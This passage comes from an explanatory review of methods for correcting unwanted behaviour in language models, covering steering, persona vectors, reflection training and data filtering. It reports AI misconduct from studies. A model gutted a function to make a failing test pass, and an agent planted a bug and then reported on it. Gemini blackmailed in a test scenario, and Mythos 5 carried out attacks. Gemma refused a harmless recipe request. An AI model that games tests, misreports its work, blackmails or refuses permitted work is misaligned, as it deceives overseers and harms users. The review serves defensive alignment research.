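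Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found that web pages about villains did not reliably make models behave like villains. Anthropic's result may differ because its texts were about Claude and other AIs. A model can connect such texts with its own role more easily than it can connect a page about a fictional tyrant.

### Acting on representations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Lee and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 before its preference training. Subtracting the direction their probe had used to detect toxicity lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, nearly as far as the training did. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6, so the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as it did after preference training. Steering doesn't alter the weights, so the old behaviour returns when steering stops.

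Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply steering to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. It starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h\rightarrow h+\alpha v$$

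A negative α suppresses the trait. A positive α during fine-tuning can also keep training from strengthening it. Suppose a set of training examples would push a model three units along the flattery direction. If the researchers add those three units themselves, the model can fit the examples without shifting in that direction. When they remove the vector after training, the model should flatter no more than it did before.

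Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes how adding the instruction "You are a malicious evil assistant" to bad training examples makes a model less misaligned once training is over and the instruction is removed. The instruction already explains the bad replies, just as the security class explained the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The same post notes that the tasks in these studies were fairly simple and questions how far the method extends.

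Casademunt and colleagues proposed the opposite approach in 2025. In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers remove an unwanted direction from the activations throughout training, so the model has to fit the examples without it. Nadaf's experiment with the persona subspace worked much the same way and showed a possible side effect, since the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

These methods prevent changes that fine-tuning would otherwise cause. They don't repair a divergence the model already has, and they require researchers to know in advance which direction to add or remove. Hewitt's experiments with artificial vectors are another reason for caution, because a direction's effect can depend on its strength.

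#### Counterfactual reflection training

A model may also have the right concept but fail to apply it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, describes a training method for this problem. The method is based on the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, training it to say something sensible about a situation when asked should also change how it acts in that situation when nobody asks.

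The researchers applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

1. They gave the model 10,000 tasks from its usual training environments and stopped each attempt at a random point.
2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying them to the task.
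4. They deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model to write the same reflection without them. The loss covered only the reflection, so the model never trained on a better way of doing the task.

In one attempt, the model replaced a function in a program with a line that did nothing, just to silence a failing test. The reflection for this example described the change as deceptive.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an AI agent had looked for bugs in some software, found none, and created one by editing the code. The model had to continue each transcript by writing a progress report. In 100 shorter scenarios, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 for openly admitting the deception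 to 1 for fully going along with it.

After training, the Jacobian lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model had written anything. To test whether these representations mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the bug reports and 63 in the role-play scenarios.

| Average score | Bug reports | Role-play scenarios |
|---|---|---|
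| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the bug reports, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked through these representations. The evidence from the role-play scenarios is weaker, because removing the directions raised the original model's score by 0.10 as well as the trained model's by 0.18. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original with the directions in place, and still scored 0.25 lower with them removed from both, so about three-quarters of the improvement must have come from something else.

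Side effects are hard to judge from these tests. Every scenario contained a deception, so a model that had become too ready to confess or to reveal its instructions would have scored very well. Businesses often have harmless reasons to keep instructions private, so a useful test would include some cases of that kind.

The training probably made Haiku 4.5's existing concept of honesty more active in situations where it was relevant, rather than teaching the model what honesty is. Mythos 5 seems to have needed that kind of correction, although the two honesty tests were much less demanding than a long hacking task.

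### Changing the data

Deleting the training examples that taught a model a bad habit, then training it again, often fails to remove the habit. The approach seemed promising for Gemini because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of the model's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns from example responses. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined the reasons for these failures.

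The study concerned three behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of the model that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open language model project. They kept the prompts the same and changed the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. The student acquired both the confusion about dates and the tendency to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher. It largely didn't when trained on the responses Olmo's developers had used, which came from other models. Responses from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 didn't cause either problem.

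To find out which responses mattered, the researchers selected small groups of prompts. They chose the 734 prompts for which at least one of the two responses mentioned a date and, for blackmail, the 540 for which at least one involved role-play. They then either replaced the responses to those prompts or dropped the prompts altogether:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the habit appear? |
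|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Yes, almost as much as with no prompts dropped |

A few hundred responses were enough to cause each habit. Replacing them prevented it, but deleting them had almost no effect.

When researchers delete an example, the model generalises from the remaining ones to handle the situation it covered. In the experiment on dates, about 9,300 of Gemini's responses remained, all in the manner of an assistant that happens to doubt the date. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was inferring a whole character from these responses or picking up milder versions of the habit that their filters had missed. Replacing a response instead of deleting it shows the model a different way to behave in that situation.

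They did find evidence against some simpler explanations. Pretraining alone hadn't caused the two habits, since they disappeared with a different teacher. Subliminal learning was an unlikely cause because the teacher and the student started from different weights. The student also didn't merely copy its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it was less confused about dates but blackmailed more often.

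Blackmail was also easier to pass on than confusion about dates. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, fewer than 1% of the total, increased blackmail, even though one of the two teachers had refused the request in these examples. The researchers think that Gemini tends to engage fully in role-play and that blackmail comes with this tendency. If so, a developer who searched the data for blackmail would be looking for the wrong concept.

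Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, regardless of which model had written the responses. A fix that works for one habit may therefore fail for another, even in the same model.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem in Olmo itself. They tried many methods of identifying the training examples responsible for the model's broad habits, but removing those examples had little effect on most of the habits they studied. These included putting text in bold, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid.

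Filtering training data can work much better before a model has learned the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered pretraining data and found that this gave open models safeguards that later tampering could not easily remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that this was more effective for larger models.

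These studies aimed to keep models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, which may explain the difference. A model can't easily work out a detailed laboratory procedure from unrelated text, but it can infer an assistant's manner from almost any of the assistant's replies. Filtering of this kind prevents some latent structure from forming, but it would be a poor way to deal with deception, because a model needs that concept to understand novels, news and fraud.

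Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method that predicts, before preference training begins, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or weaken. The predictions matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. The method also traces each behaviour to the examples responsible, so developers may not have to guess which examples matter. They can then change the data or the training before the model learns the behaviour.

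### Changing people's expectations

Sometimes people can learn the model's concepts instead of changing the model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this will require new words. If researchers find a neuron that responds to something like sentiment and call it the "sentiment neuron", they are likely to assume that it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the neuron represents.

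One method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. The method therefore leaves the latent structure unchanged and gives people a new way to refer to part of it.

In one test, researchers asked the open model Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The researchers trained a new word on examples of varied responses, and Gemma's guesses varied much more when the prompt contained that word.

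Another new word was meant to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to write an extremely "not good" one, on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

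The refusal is informative because few people asked for a bad recipe would think of refusing. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so its notion of a bad answer included them. But the word captured only part of Gemma's preferences. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for the "not good" ones.

One objection is that ordinary language can already describe any concept in enough words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to define "house" every time, and that short words combine easily with others. This seems right for concepts that people use often. A single word would be handy for the category in the earlier example, where a model groups together anything that somebody will check later. But somebody would first have to discover the category, and the new word wouldn't explain what it covers.

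Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself to play far better than any person. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts beyond human chess knowledge and kept those that seemed teachable. They taught these to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. Hewitt and colleagues cite this as proof that the concepts were alien but learnable.

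These were exceptional students, and the researchers had selected concepts that looked possible to teach. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, or whether ordinary players could learn any. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can only learn concepts within reach of what they already understand.

### Checking whether a correction reached the structure

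Good behaviour after a correction doesn't show what changed inside the model. For example, GPT-2 became less toxic while the vectors that promote toxic text remained intact. Testing the model in new situations helps, because a shallow correction is more likely to fail there, but a correction that only bypasses the unwanted structure can also work in many situations.

Researchers can compare representations before and after training, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with the lizards. This shows whether the structure changed, but not whether the model's behaviour depends on the change. Researchers can test that more directly by removing the new structure, as in the experiment with reflection training. If the bad behaviour returns, the improvement depended on the structure they removed.

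Even this test has gaps. *A global workspace in language models* quotes the Jacobian lens researchers as reporting that the part of a concept's representation the lens picks out typically contains only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, so removing that part leaves most of the representation in place. The test also can't show that the structure behind the old behaviour has gone, because a model could acquire a helpful representation and keep the harmful one.

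Researchers can check whether a correction left traces of the old behaviour by trying to bring it back. Lee and colleagues did so by changing only seven keys. O'Brien and colleagues measured success by resistance to tampering. A correction that survives a lot of further training is more likely to have removed something. A failed attempt to restore the behaviour is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack might still work.

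Tools that read activations can suggest what to test, but their readings may not help predict behaviour. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's unexpected behaviour. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. If words about honesty appear in a model's activations after training, researchers still have to check how the model behaves.

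For a model like Mythos 5, a good check would be to repeat the experiment in which researchers edited its notes to say that the maintainer was real. If the edit now stopped the attacks, and the attacks resumed when researchers suppressed the representation of a real person coming to harm, the correction would have supplied the missing connection. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model had recognised the replay as a test.
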